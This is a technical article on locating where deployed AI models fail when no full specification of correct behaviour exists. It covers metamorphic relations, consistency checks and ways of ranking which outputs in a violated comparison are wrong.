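# Locating where a deployed AI model fails when no full specification of correct behaviour exists

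## What a failure is when no one can state every correct answer

In software engineering, fault localisation means finding where a defective program goes wrong. The search usually begins with a failed test, in which the program returned something other than the known correct output. Many deployed AI models offer no such starting point. For example, no one could list the right answers to everything customers will type into an insurer's chat assistant. But people can state properties that any correct assistant must have, such as giving the same answer to a question and to its paraphrase. When the assistant violates such a property, something has probably gone wrong, and researchers have developed methods for narrowing down where.

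### The oracle problem

Testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct an *oracle*. It can be a table of expected results, a formal specification or a person who reads the outputs. A full oracle decides every case. Barr, Harman and colleagues define one, the "ground truth" oracle, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, but concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Testers therefore work with incomplete oracles, and the difficulty of getting a usable verdict is called the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) apply the term both where no oracle exists and where one exists but takes too many resources to use.

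The problem is older than modern machine learning. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines and prints −0.5365 for the input 12. A tester could check that answer with a trusted calculator. Chen and colleagues describe a harder case, a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. To verify its answer directly, a tester would have to list every path between the points, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. In both cases, everybody agrees on what a correct answer would be because the definitions of "sine" and "shortest path" fix it, and the only difficulty is checking the program's output.

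Learned models usually lack a full definition of correct behaviour as well. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* contrasts a function that returns the date after a given date with a model that detects cancer in medical scans. The calendar determines the right output for every valid date, so a single wrong date counts as a bug. For the scans, developers have a general aim and a collection of scans paired with diagnoses, but no rule for diagnosing a new scan. They used machine learning because they could not write such a rule.

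Generated text, unlike a cancer diagnosis, often has no single right answer. For example, many different summaries of the same email discussion would be acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) as "distributional rather than point-valued". The same query may produce different but equally acceptable responses on different runs, and what is acceptable may depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead is asking. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) adds that human labellers may disagree about what "correct" looks like.

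Labels, the right answers attached to inputs, are also expensive. A deployed model receives a steady supply of inputs, but they arrive unlabelled. Terragni estimates that confidence in a language model often requires tests on millions of inputs, far more than anyone can pay people to label. Many developers now adapt a ready-made model with a handful of examples, so they never assemble the labelled collection that earlier developers needed for training and could have reused for testing. Crashes don't help much either. Testers can recognise a crash in conventional software as a failure without any specification, but a language model tends to give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones.

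Many teams use another language model to judge the output. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) classifies these judges, or oracles, by the source of their authority. The source matters because two automated checks may look identical even though one encodes a written specification and the other encodes only a model's guess. A judge whose verdict rests on the insurer's policy document is applying a standard, but without such a source, the judge's correctness is in doubt along with that of the model being tested.

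### Failures, faults and partial checks

A *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input. A *fault* is the defect that causes failures, whether in a program, a model or the process that trained the model. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) make the same distinction for neural networks in *TOPOMAP*, where a failure is observed misbehaviour, such as an incorrect prediction.

Inferring faults from failures is uncertain. In their experiments, De Vita and colleagues introduced faults by deliberately corrupting the development or training of a model, so they knew which faults there were to find, unlike the owner of a deployed model. They also describe earlier work by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who grouped mispredicted inputs by similarity and assumed that each group came from a distinct fault. That may often be true, but two different faults could produce similar-looking errors.

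*Machine Learning in Production* recommends dropping the term "model bug". It argues that everyone expects a learned model to make some mistakes, so a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject it, and that it is more useful to ask whether the model fits its purpose. This is a fair point about judging a model as a whole, but we can still call a particular answer wrong and ask why wrong answers are concentrated in one place.

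Without a full oracle, testers use *partial checks*, which test properties that every correct model must satisfy. Some apply to a single output, such as the requirement that a sine lie between −1 and 1. Others, called *metamorphic relations*, compare outputs on related inputs. The tester derives one or more *follow-up inputs* from a *source input* and judges the resulting *metamorphic group* together. For example, sin(x) must equal sin(π − x) in the sine program, and the insurer's assistant must give an equivalent answer when a question is paraphrased.

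If all outputs in a group are correct, the relation holds. So if the relation does not hold, at least one output is wrong, though the comparison does not show which. The relation can also hold when outputs are wrong, so it is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

Two very bad assistants could answer questions about a home insurance policy that covers burst pipes but not flooding. One always answers "yes", and the other always gives the opposite of the right answer.

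| Question | Right answer | Always "yes" | Always the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover burst pipes? | yes | yes | no |
| Will the policy pay for burst pipes? | yes | yes | no |
| Does the policy cover flooding? | no | yes | yes |
| Will the policy pay for flooding? | no | yes | yes |
| Does the policy exclude flooding? | yes | yes | no |

The assistant that always answers "yes" passes both paraphrase comparisons, and would pass any other paraphrase test, while misinforming every customer who asks whether the policy covers flooding. It fails a further relation, which requires opposite answers to "cover" and "exclude", because it answers "yes" to both. But the contrary assistant passes all three comparisons and is wrong on all five questions.

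Constant answers can also be a problem in practice. *Machine Learning in Production* gives the example of a screening programme where about 1 patient in 2,000 has cancer. A model that always reports "no cancer" is right in 99.9 percent of cases but misses every tumour. It would also pass a check that cropping the edge of a scan leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, and *sound* if everything it accepts is correct. A valid partial check is complete but not sound. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a full set of metamorphic relations, if anyone could compile one, might still fall short of an oracle. The gap can be small in practice. They report a study of six conventional programs in which three to six varied relations per program, on average, exposed at least 90 percent of the faults that a real oracle could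 detect. This may not carry over to learned models, because those programs had definitions from which to derive the relations.

Chen and colleagues define a necessary property as one that can be logically deduced from the algorithm, as the sine identity can. But no algorithm implies that two English sentences mean the same thing. A person or another model has to judge that, and may be wrong. So a *violation*, a case where a partial check does not hold, may be a real failure or a false alarm. Terragni's group inspected 937 violations from language models by hand and found that about 62 percent were real failures.

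### Three questions inside "where does it fail?"

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers "yes" when a customer asks whether the policy covers burst pipes and "no" when the same customer rephrases the question. A tester first needs to find out which answer is wrong. Here the tester could check the policy document, but in general no such document exists, and the tester has to infer which answer is wrong from other evidence, such as the model's answers to further paraphrases.

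Someone responsible for the service will also want to know which group of inputs the trouble affects. The contradictions may be rare overall but common among questions about policies sold before a certain year. A *failure region* is a part of the input space where a model fails more often than elsewhere. Averages hide such regions because a small group of inputs barely changes the overall figure. *Machine Learning in Production* cites a voice assistant that misidentified 35 percent more words when the speakers were Black.

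An engineer needs to know which part of the system is at fault to repair the assistant. It might consist of a search component that retrieves policy documents, a language model that writes the answer and a filter that screens it. If the search component fetched an outdated document, retraining the language model would not help. The fault is harder to locate in agents because their steps build on one another. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Terragni points out that the cause may also be spread over the model's billions of parameters and originate in training data that the deploying company never saw. In conventional software, a failing test normally leads to a location in the code, but a model's failure may have no such location.

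These are three different things to look for, and finding one does not mean finding the others. A tester who knows that the second phrasing received the wrong answer still does not know whether the search component or the language model produced the error. A tester can map a failure region without access to the model's internals, as De Vita and colleagues do by grouping inputs only by the features of the inputs themselves, but locating a faulty part requires at least a record of what the parts did.

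### Two traditions and a common procedure

The methods come from software debugging and machine-learning error analysis, which developed largely separately. In debugging, an engineer runs a program on many tests and looks for code that the failing runs have in common. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) surveys one large family of such techniques. In error analysis, a developer compares a model's predictions with labels, divides the test data by some characteristic, and looks for groups with poor accuracy. The engineer expects to find a fault that someone can fix, whereas the developer expects some errors anyway and checks whether they are concentrated somewhere that matters.

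The word "slice" has two meanings here. A *program slice* is the set of program statements involved in one execution or affecting one result. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) uses the word in this sense. In a function that computes the next date, the statements that handle leap years do not affect the result for 3 July, so a slice for that result omits them and the engineer has less code to read. A *data slice* is a set of inputs that share a describable characteristic, such as all scans of patients under ten. A scan can belong to many data slices, and the overlap of two data slices is also a data slice. A *metamorphic slice* combines the program slices of all runs in one metamorphic group.

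Debugging and error analysis both require a way to judge whether behaviour is correct. Debugging uses tests that pass or fail, and error analysis uses labels. Partial checks can substitute for either, so methods from both traditions can work on the same violations, and the work tends to follow the same order.

Testers first choose properties, take source inputs from logs or generate them, derive the follow-up inputs and run the model on all of them. They then collect the violations, but should also keep the satisfied checks. If every violation involves a question about flooding, that means little unless testers know how many flooding questions caused no violation.

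Testers next decide which outputs in each violated group are suspect. Some methods skip this step and treat the whole group as suspect, which is reasonable for showing that a program is faulty but less so for describing the inputs on which a model errs. Testers then either rank the possible causes, using a formula that scores each one by how often it appears in violated checks compared with satisfied ones, or group the inputs and look for regions where violations cluster.

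This process produces a hypothesis, and the last step is to confirm it on fresh data. *Machine Learning in Production* shows why with an example of 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers, where each row has a random label. There is nothing to learn, so a model should be right about half the time. But if someone picks the 25 columns that best match the labels before setting any test data aside, the reported accuracy rises to 0.76. A search through thousands of candidate slices or components runs the same risk, because some of them will coincide with the violations by chance. Confirming a suspected group of inputs means gathering new inputs that fit its description and counting the violations again, with repeated runs if the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Confirming a suspected part means repairing or replacing it and rerunning the checks on inputs that were not used in the ranking.

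## Partial checks: properties that any correct model must satisfy

Testers begin by choosing properties, and every later step depends on that choice. A property that is too weak misses wrong answers, and one that correct answers can violate leads testers to investigate failures that never happened.

### How one test works

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

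R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), where n is at least 2

Here f is the model and the x's are inputs. The *input relation* R_i describes how the inputs are connected, for example that x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁. The *output relation* R_o describes what must then be true of the outputs, for example that f(x₁) equals f(x₂). The model violates the property when R_i is true and R_o is false. If x₂ is not a paraphrase of x₁, the implication holds whatever the outputs are, so a difference between them is not a violation.

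*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes their testing tool, gives an example test of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The source input is a passage, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", with a question about which features glaciers form. The instructions tell the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if the answer isn't there. The chosen relation is that extra spaces must not change the answer. The tool inserts spaces at random and sends both versions to the model with identical instructions. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces, so the tool reported a violation.

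"Unknown" was the correct answer because the passage mentions where glaciers form but not anything they create. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the model had to answer from the passage alone. The tool required none of this information because it only had to compare two answers.

### The main kinds of relation

The simplest relations require *invariance*, meaning that the output stays the same. They are also the most common in the literature Cho and colleagues searched. In one of their examples, GPT-4 performed natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. It answered "neutral" for one pair of sentences and "entailment" after a paraphrase. The next most common relations require the output to change, for example when someone adds "not" to a statement, so they catch the assistant that always answers "yes".

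Other relations limit the direction in which an output may change. Adding a sentence of praise to a film review should not lower its sentiment score. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked language models to predict the men's 100-metre world record for a series of future years. Nobody knows the right figures, but a record time cannot go up, so predictions that rise from one year to a later one must contain an error.

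Symmetry and transitivity come from logic. The shortest path from a to b in an undirected network is as long as the shortest path from b to a, so a tester can swap the endpoints and compare the lengths. A model that extracts relationships from text should give the same relationship when the tester swaps two spouses, and the inverse relationship for a parent and a child. By transitivity, if sentence A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so a model must not report that A contradicts C.

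These relations differ greatly in strength. In tests by Cho and colleagues, the violation rate for the transitivity relation rounded to zero over about 3,000 groups, while the rate for the relation that swaps unequal partners, such as parent and child, was 80 percent. The transitivity relation rules out only one of three possible answers, so a model that wrongly labels A and C as unrelated still passes.

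A *round trip* applies an operation and then its inverse. For example, if a program encrypts a text and decrypts the result with the same key, it should return the original text. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the encryption function used a default key instead of the one supplied. Encrypted text looks like gibberish whichever key produced it, so a tester who ran only that function could easily miss the fault, but the round trip fails. A round trip would not detect the fault if both functions returned their input unchanged, because the original text would come back without ever having been encrypted.

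*Wrong yet Confident* (Padilla, 2026) applied a round-trip check to three geocoders, services that convert map coordinates to addresses and back. The test used 24,501 coordinates from food deliveries in Bayamón, Puerto Rico. Google's service found a street address for 13,221 of them. In 10 percent of those cases, converting the address back gave a point more than 2 kilometres from the original, and the service signalled no error. The figures for the other two services were 0.5 and 0.04 percent.

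Finally, some relations follow from the rules of logic and probability. The probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't must sum to 1. If one event implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup therefore had to give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage.

### Checks on a single output

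Some properties, such as the limits on a sine, can be checked on a single output, with no follow-up input. A probability of 1.2 is wrong whatever the event. Programmers write such properties into their code as *assertions*, which report an error if the property is false while the program is running. The insurer in our example could require that every clause cited in an answer exists in the customer's policy, and that no promised payment exceeds the policy's limit.

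Assertions suit a live service because they need only the answer the model has already given. A metamorphic test needs at least one more answer, and LLMORPH makes two or three model calls for each source input. The insurer might therefore run assertions on every reply and metamorphic tests on a sample. A failed assertion also shows which output is wrong, whereas a violated relation leaves at least two outputs that could be wrong.

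But assertions miss any wrong answer that looks normal. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, cite earlier comparisons in which metamorphic testing consistently detected more faults than assertions did, sometimes at a higher running cost. Padilla found 30 geocoding results that were more than 10 kilometres off after a round trip. All 30 carried the service's strongest label for precision, so a check of whether the service had returned a confident result would have caught none of them. (That the round trip caught all 30 is true by construction, because Padilla used the round trip to define them.)

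The two kinds of check can also work together. Liu and colleagues describe an older technique in which a program that gets a sine above 1 for the angle t tries again with π − t. The assertion detects the failure, and because the two angles have the same sine, the second attempt may give the right answer.

### How close a few relations come to a full oracle

The claim that three to six relations can be 90 percent as effective as an oracle comes from the experiment by Liu and colleagues. They gave computing students a three-hour lesson, then ninety minutes per program to write relations for five Java programs, which performed tasks such as multiplying matrices and solving the knapsack problem. The students produced 99 valid relations, which exposed three real faults in the original programs before the main experiment began.

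The researchers then made more than 4,700 faulty copies of the corrected programs, each with one deliberate fault, and ran about a thousand tests on each copy. They compared three ways of noticing a fault: waiting for a crash, checking the relations, and comparing every output with that of the correct program, which served as the oracle. Their score is

(faults found with relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found with the oracle − faults found by crashes)

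Suppose that crashes reveal 100 faults, the oracle 500 and the relations 460. The score is (460 − 100)/(500 − 100), or 0.9. So "90 percent" is a share of the gap between having no oracle and having one, not of all faults. The average number of relations needed to reach 0.9 ranged from three to six, depending on the program.

The choice of relations mattered a lot. Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 0.9 alone, but 14 scored below 0.1. Four assessors grouped the relations they judged similar, and sets drawn from different groups found more faults than random sets of the same size. A tester with time for five relations should therefore choose from different groups rather than use five variations on paraphrasing.

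This result is less encouraging for deployed models than it sounds. The programs had exact definitions, so a trainer could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute. Liu and colleagues also counted a fault as found if a single violation occurred anywhere in a thousand runs. One violation is enough to show that a program is faulty, but locating a model's failures requires finding the individual wrong answers, and a relation may miss most of those.

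### Half a million tests on language models

Cho and colleagues ran the largest such study of language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated usable relations, and compiled 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, scoring sentiment, and extracting relationships. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on 1,000 inputs per task from standard labelled datasets. The tests comprised about 560,000 metamorphic groups.

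On average, 18 percent of the groups violated their relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14 percent, and Hermes 2 had the highest, at 21 percent. Rates varied more by task than by model, from 12 percent for question answering to 32 percent for extracting relationships.

Because the datasets came with labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was right:

| | Source answer matches label | Source answer differs from label |
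|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The 11 percent are cases that labelled tests missed. In each, the source answer was right, so the follow-up answer was probably wrong, and the dataset had no label for the follow-up. The figure is a percentage of all groups, not of failures as the paper's introduction says. It is an upper limit on the missed failures, because some of these violations were false alarms.

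Checking the relations missed most of the answers that the labels marked wrong. The source answer differed from the label in 37 percent of groups, but only 10 in every 37 of those groups violated the relation. In question answering, about one in eight did. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the source input wrong often gets the follow-up wrong in a similar way, so the two answers agree. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been acceptable, especially in relationship extraction, where a dataset lists one label but several may be true. Even so, a tester who looks only at violations sees a minority of the wrong answers, and these may not be representative of the rest.

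About 62 percent of the violations that the researchers inspected by hand were real. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its method and results. The researchers planned to take three violations from each of the 324 combinations of model, task and relation, which makes at most 972, but some relations had hardly any violations to sample. Either number is possible, but 967 is more likely to be right because it appears in the description of the inspection itself. Terragni's article also gives 937, probably repeating the mistake. The difference has little effect on the 62 percent. It matters more that every combination counted equally, however many violations it produced, so 62 percent is not an estimate for all violations together. The share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and the task.

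Language models can give different answers to the same input, so some violations might be accidents of a single run. Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 groups that had failed until each had ten runs. The violation appeared in at least six runs in 62 percent of the groups, and in all ten runs in 28 percent. But repetition doesn't separate real failures from false alarms. About a fifth of each recurred in every run, as did 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation. If the transformation changes what the follow-up question means, a good model will keep answering it differently.

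All three models are now old, and the newer measurements are narrower. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, reports tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on yes-or-no questions. Small changes in wording flipped few answers in some settings and over 30 percent in others. Those models are dated too. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on judging whether an edit to a program was correct. Adding harmless changes to the programs left both models' performance about the same. GPT-5.4's few errors came mostly from extra variable declarations, and added comments caused none. This suggests that newer models resist simple disturbances better, at least on code, and that testers will need harder relations to find the remaining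 failures. The 18 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate for current models.

### Where false alarms come from

The most common cause in the study by Cho and colleagues was a transformation that changed the meaning of the input. One relation adds a spelling mistake, which should leave the answer the same. It turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a person might not understand either. Whether a transformation is safe also depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review leaves a simple positive label unchanged, but it could reasonably raise a sentiment score on a continuous scale. When the output is supposed to differ, the transformation may instead change the input too little.

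*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) filters out bad transformations with a second model that estimates whether one text implies another. It takes the lower of two probabilities:

min(P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x))

The filter must check implication in both directions. "A pipe burst in the customer's empty house" implies "a pipe burst in the customer's house", so a check in that direction alone would accept the shorter sentence as equivalent. The shorter sentence doesn't imply that the house was empty, a detail that may decide whether the insurer pays. The reverse probability is therefore low, and the filter rejects the pair. The models that estimate these probabilities accept ungrammatical sentences, so the method also checks whether the new sentence sounds natural. The filter can also make mistakes, and these may be on the same difficult sentences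 that the model under test gets wrong.

A second cause of false alarms is poor comparison of outputs. Cho and colleagues compared free text using a small language model that scores similarity in meaning. They counted two answers as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4, after adjusting these thresholds on trial data. In question answering, 31 percent of the false alarms arose because the comparison failed to match "unknown" with a paraphrase. In relationship extraction, 24 percent arose because two different answers were both right, as when Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. These errors did not occur in natural language inference, because the model could only choose among three fixed words. An insurer that wants fewer false alarms could make its assistant add a plain "covered" or "not covered" to each reply and compare only that.

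The third cause is a relation that does not hold for the case at hand. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a program that adds two numbers. The relation was that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 must increase the sum. With random digits from 0 to 9, it held 99 percent of the time. The exception was 0 + 0, where the program was right and the relation was wrong. This cause was rare in the study of language models, where the inspectors found one violation in which the relation made no sense for the input. However, they were using relations that other researchers had already published, and newly written ones are likely to fail in this way more often.

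Duque-Torres and colleagues propose to find such exceptions automatically by searching a log of tests for input patterns associated with violations. A search for failure regions works in nearly the same way, so a cluster of violations may indicate either a weakness in the model or an exception to the relation, and someone has to read examples to find out which. Their rule of thumb is that a relation violated in every test probably doesn't apply. This is sensible for a program that adds numbers, but a model that is always wrong about flooding could also violate a valid relation in every test.

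### Models whose answers people cannot grade

In the studies described so far, a person could have worked out the right answer with enough time. Fluri and colleagues studied cases where that is impossible or nearly impossible. For example, no human can reliably grade a single evaluation by a chess engine that plays far better than any human. But anyone who knows the rules can see that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling rights leaves the position equally good, so the engine's evaluation should stay the same.

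Researchers tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used 200,000 boards whose rating should stay the same when the board is rotated or mirrored. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in about 20 percent of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. When the researchers replaced random sampling with an algorithm that searched for inconsistencies, they found up to nine times as many serious failures in a stronger setting of the engine. A violation rate therefore depends heavily on how the tester chose the inputs.

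The same team asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model refused bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but an extra crime should never be a reason to grant it.

Forecasts are also hard to grade, because their outcomes aren't known yet. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, but Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's sums were off by more than 0.2 in 11 percent of pairs. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, GPT-4 was off by more than 0.2 on the scale they used in 59 percent of cases.

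Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, improved on this simple measure. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite sum to 1.1, and probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9. Both miss by 0.1, but the second pair is worse, because it treats something as almost impossible without treating its opposite as almost certain. Their measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, it is

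−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The result is zero when p and q sum to 1. It is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. Paleka and colleagues counted a result of 0.01 or more as a violation, to exclude small fluctuations between runs. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the tests with negated questions.

They then tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate, using questions whose answers had since become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). A lower score is better, so a positive correlation means the less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The table gives the correlations for six of their ten checks, first for questions from prediction markets and then for those based on news articles. It also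 shows whether a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything would pass each check.

| Check | Requirement | Always 50% | Markets | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Either event | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
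| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The lazy forecaster passes every check except the last three of the ten in the table. It fails the conditional check, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it answers 0.5. Those three checks also mostly tracked accuracy better. Five of their six correlations with accuracy exceed 0.6, compared with one of fourteen for the other seven checks. This makes sense because a forecaster can pass the other seven without knowing anything, so passing them is little evidence of knowing more.

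These correlations are limited evidence because Paleka and colleagues tested only eight language models in various set-ups, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on a general knowledge test also predicted forecasting accuracy, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten consistency checks combined. Paleka and colleagues also cite a study of factual questions that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases.

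Consistency is also easier to improve than accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions to make them more consistent. It improved on the checks they had targeted, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, large violations of the negation check fell from 11 to 3 percent, but those of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5 to 17 percent. A team that tunes its model on some checks should reserve others for finding failures.

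### Generating relations with language models

People have traditionally written metamorphic relations by hand, which takes time and subject knowledge. Language models can now propose them from manuals, requirements, legal texts or source code, and 34 of the 93 studies surveyed by Zheng and colleagues use language models to automate some part of metamorphic testing. Validating the proposed relations is harder. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT suggested relations for nine software systems and experts checked them. Some suggestions were new and useful, but the study concluded that people still had to validate them.

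Xu and colleagues automate much of the validation for conventional programs. Their tool, MR-Coupler, first finds pairs of related functions, such as "encrypt" and "decrypt", by comparing their names, data types and the other functions they call. A language model then proposes a relation between the two functions and writes a test for it. The tool runs the test with many more inputs on the original program and on copies with deliberate faults. A valid relation should hold at least as often on the original as on the faulty copies, so the tool discards tests that pass less often on the original. MR-Coupler produced valid tests for over 90 percent of its tasks, with 37 percent fewer false alarms than the comparison methods. Its tests detected 22 of 50 real bugs.

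This kind of filter is harder to apply to the insurer's assistant. It requires many faulty copies of the system, which are easy to make when a fault is a changed line of code but take far more resources when it means corrupting the training of a large model. It also depends on the original system being mostly right.

In some fields, mathematics guarantees the relations that a correct model must satisfy. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) uses such relations to check a language model's translations of optimisation problems from words into equations. If the problem is to find the cheapest delivery schedule, for instance, relaxing a constraint can never raise the lowest achievable cost. The paper calls optimisation a rare case and notes that testers elsewhere guess their relations, extract them from existing material or collect them from crowds, so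 the relations themselves may be wrong. For an insurance assistant, the practical course is to let a language model suggest relations, then have someone who knows the policies read them and a sample of the follow-up questions before anyone counts a violation.

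## Which input in a violated comparison the model got wrong

When a model gives different answers to a question and its paraphrase, either answer may be wrong, and if more than two answers are possible, both may be wrong. When GPT-4 switched from "neutral" to "entailment" in the paraphrase test by Cho and colleagues, the second answer was the wrong one. The text did not imply that a man was performing, because he could have been playing at home.

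Fluri and colleagues found the reverse in a chess position from a master-level game. Leela Chess Zero estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to zero, although playing the best move should barely change the evaluation. The first evaluation was wrong because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate. In both cases, the researchers needed evidence from outside the comparison to tell which output was wrong.

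### How the wrong choice misplaces a failure

Suppose the insurer's testers take 1,000 questions in customers' own words, generate a formal rewording of each, and find 100 violations, all caused by the assistant's mistakes on the formal versions. Testers who blame the source inputs will report a failure rate of 10 percent for customers' wording, where the true rate is zero, and will find nothing wrong with formal wording. Testers who blame both members of each pair will report 10 percent for each style and miss the difference between them.

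Blaming the wrong input can mislead testers only about characteristics that the transformation changes, such as length, formality or spelling. A question about a policy from 2015 is still about that policy after someone rewords it, so testers who make this mistake can still discover that failures cluster among old policies.

A tester can also avoid choosing between the two inputs. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) describes a method that merges each pair into one case. If the source tax return has an income of $10,000 and the follow-up return has $12,000, the method records a single case with both incomes and labels it passed or failed. It then searches for conditions that separate the failed cases from the passed ones. These conditions describe which pairs of returns the software treats inconsistently. That may be enough for a programmer who can read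 the tax code, but it doesn't show which return the software got wrong.

### Scoring each input across its groups

Many debugging techniques require a list of failed runs, and a violated relation does not supply one. *Identifying Failed Test Cases Through Metamorphic Testing* (2017) proposed using metamorphic testing to estimate how likely each input is to be a failed test case. In 2025 Zheng and colleagues published a fuller method, FAILTIM, which uses the overlap between metamorphic groups, since one input can belong to several. An input with a wrong output tends to cause violations in many of its groups. An input with a correct output may also appear in a violated group, but its other groups should mostly hold. FAILTIM therefore scores each input by how often its groups are violated, using a risk formula borrowed from software debugging. Zheng and colleagues tried 30 such formulas on nine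 programs, all of them conventional software.

For example, a tester compares a source input s with four follow-up inputs, a, b, c and d. The first three comparisons are violated and the fourth holds. The tester also compares a with b and b with c, and both comparisons hold. One common formula, Ochiai, gives each input the score

(violated groups containing the input) / √(all violated groups × all groups containing the input)

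There are three violated groups in total, so the scores are:

| Input | Violated groups containing it | All groups containing it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 3 | 4 | 3/√12 = 0.87 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1/√6 = 0.41 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1/√6 = 0.41 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 1/√9 = 0.33 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The source input, s, ranks well above the others because it disagrees with three of its four partners, while a, b and c each disagree only with s.

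### When several wrong answers agree

Suppose all five inputs are rewordings of one question, whether the policy covers burst pipes. The assistant answers "yes" to s and d and "no" to a, b and c. If the policy doesn't cover burst pipes, s is wrong and the ranking correctly puts it at the top. If the policy does cover them, s is right, and a, b and c share one mistake. Every comparison comes out the same in both cases, so the table and the ranking do too. Another formula wouldn't help, because all the formulas start from the same counts.

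The ranking is flawed even if s is wrong. Since d received the same answer as s, it must also be wrong, yet it scores 0. (The inference holds only when the relation requires equal answers. Under a looser relation, such as a forecast that must not rise, s could be wrong and d right.) The score is 0 because the tester compared d only with s. If the tester compares all ten pairs, s and d both score 0.61 and the others 0.41. So for paraphrases, the ranking amounts to a majority vote, here three to two.

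When some inputs are never compared with each other, the ranking can put an input with the majority answer first. Suppose a tester compares a source with nine paraphrases but never compares the paraphrases with each other. The model's answers to five paraphrases match its answer to the source, and its answers to the other four do not. The source scores 0.67 and each of those four scores 0.50, so the source ranks as most likely to be wrong, although its answer has a majority of six to four.

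Engineers faced the same problem decades ago when they tried to identify faulty processors by giving several processors the same task and comparing the results. *A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis* (Duarte, Ziwich and Albini, 2011) describes two early models that differ in one assumption. In Malek's 1980 model, a faulty processor never produces the same result as any other processor, even another faulty one, so any two that agree must be sound. An observer who can compare every pair can therefore identify all the faulty processors, as long as at least two are sound. In the model that Chwa and Hakimi proposed a year later, two faulty processors may agree or disagree, so agreement does not prove that either is sound.

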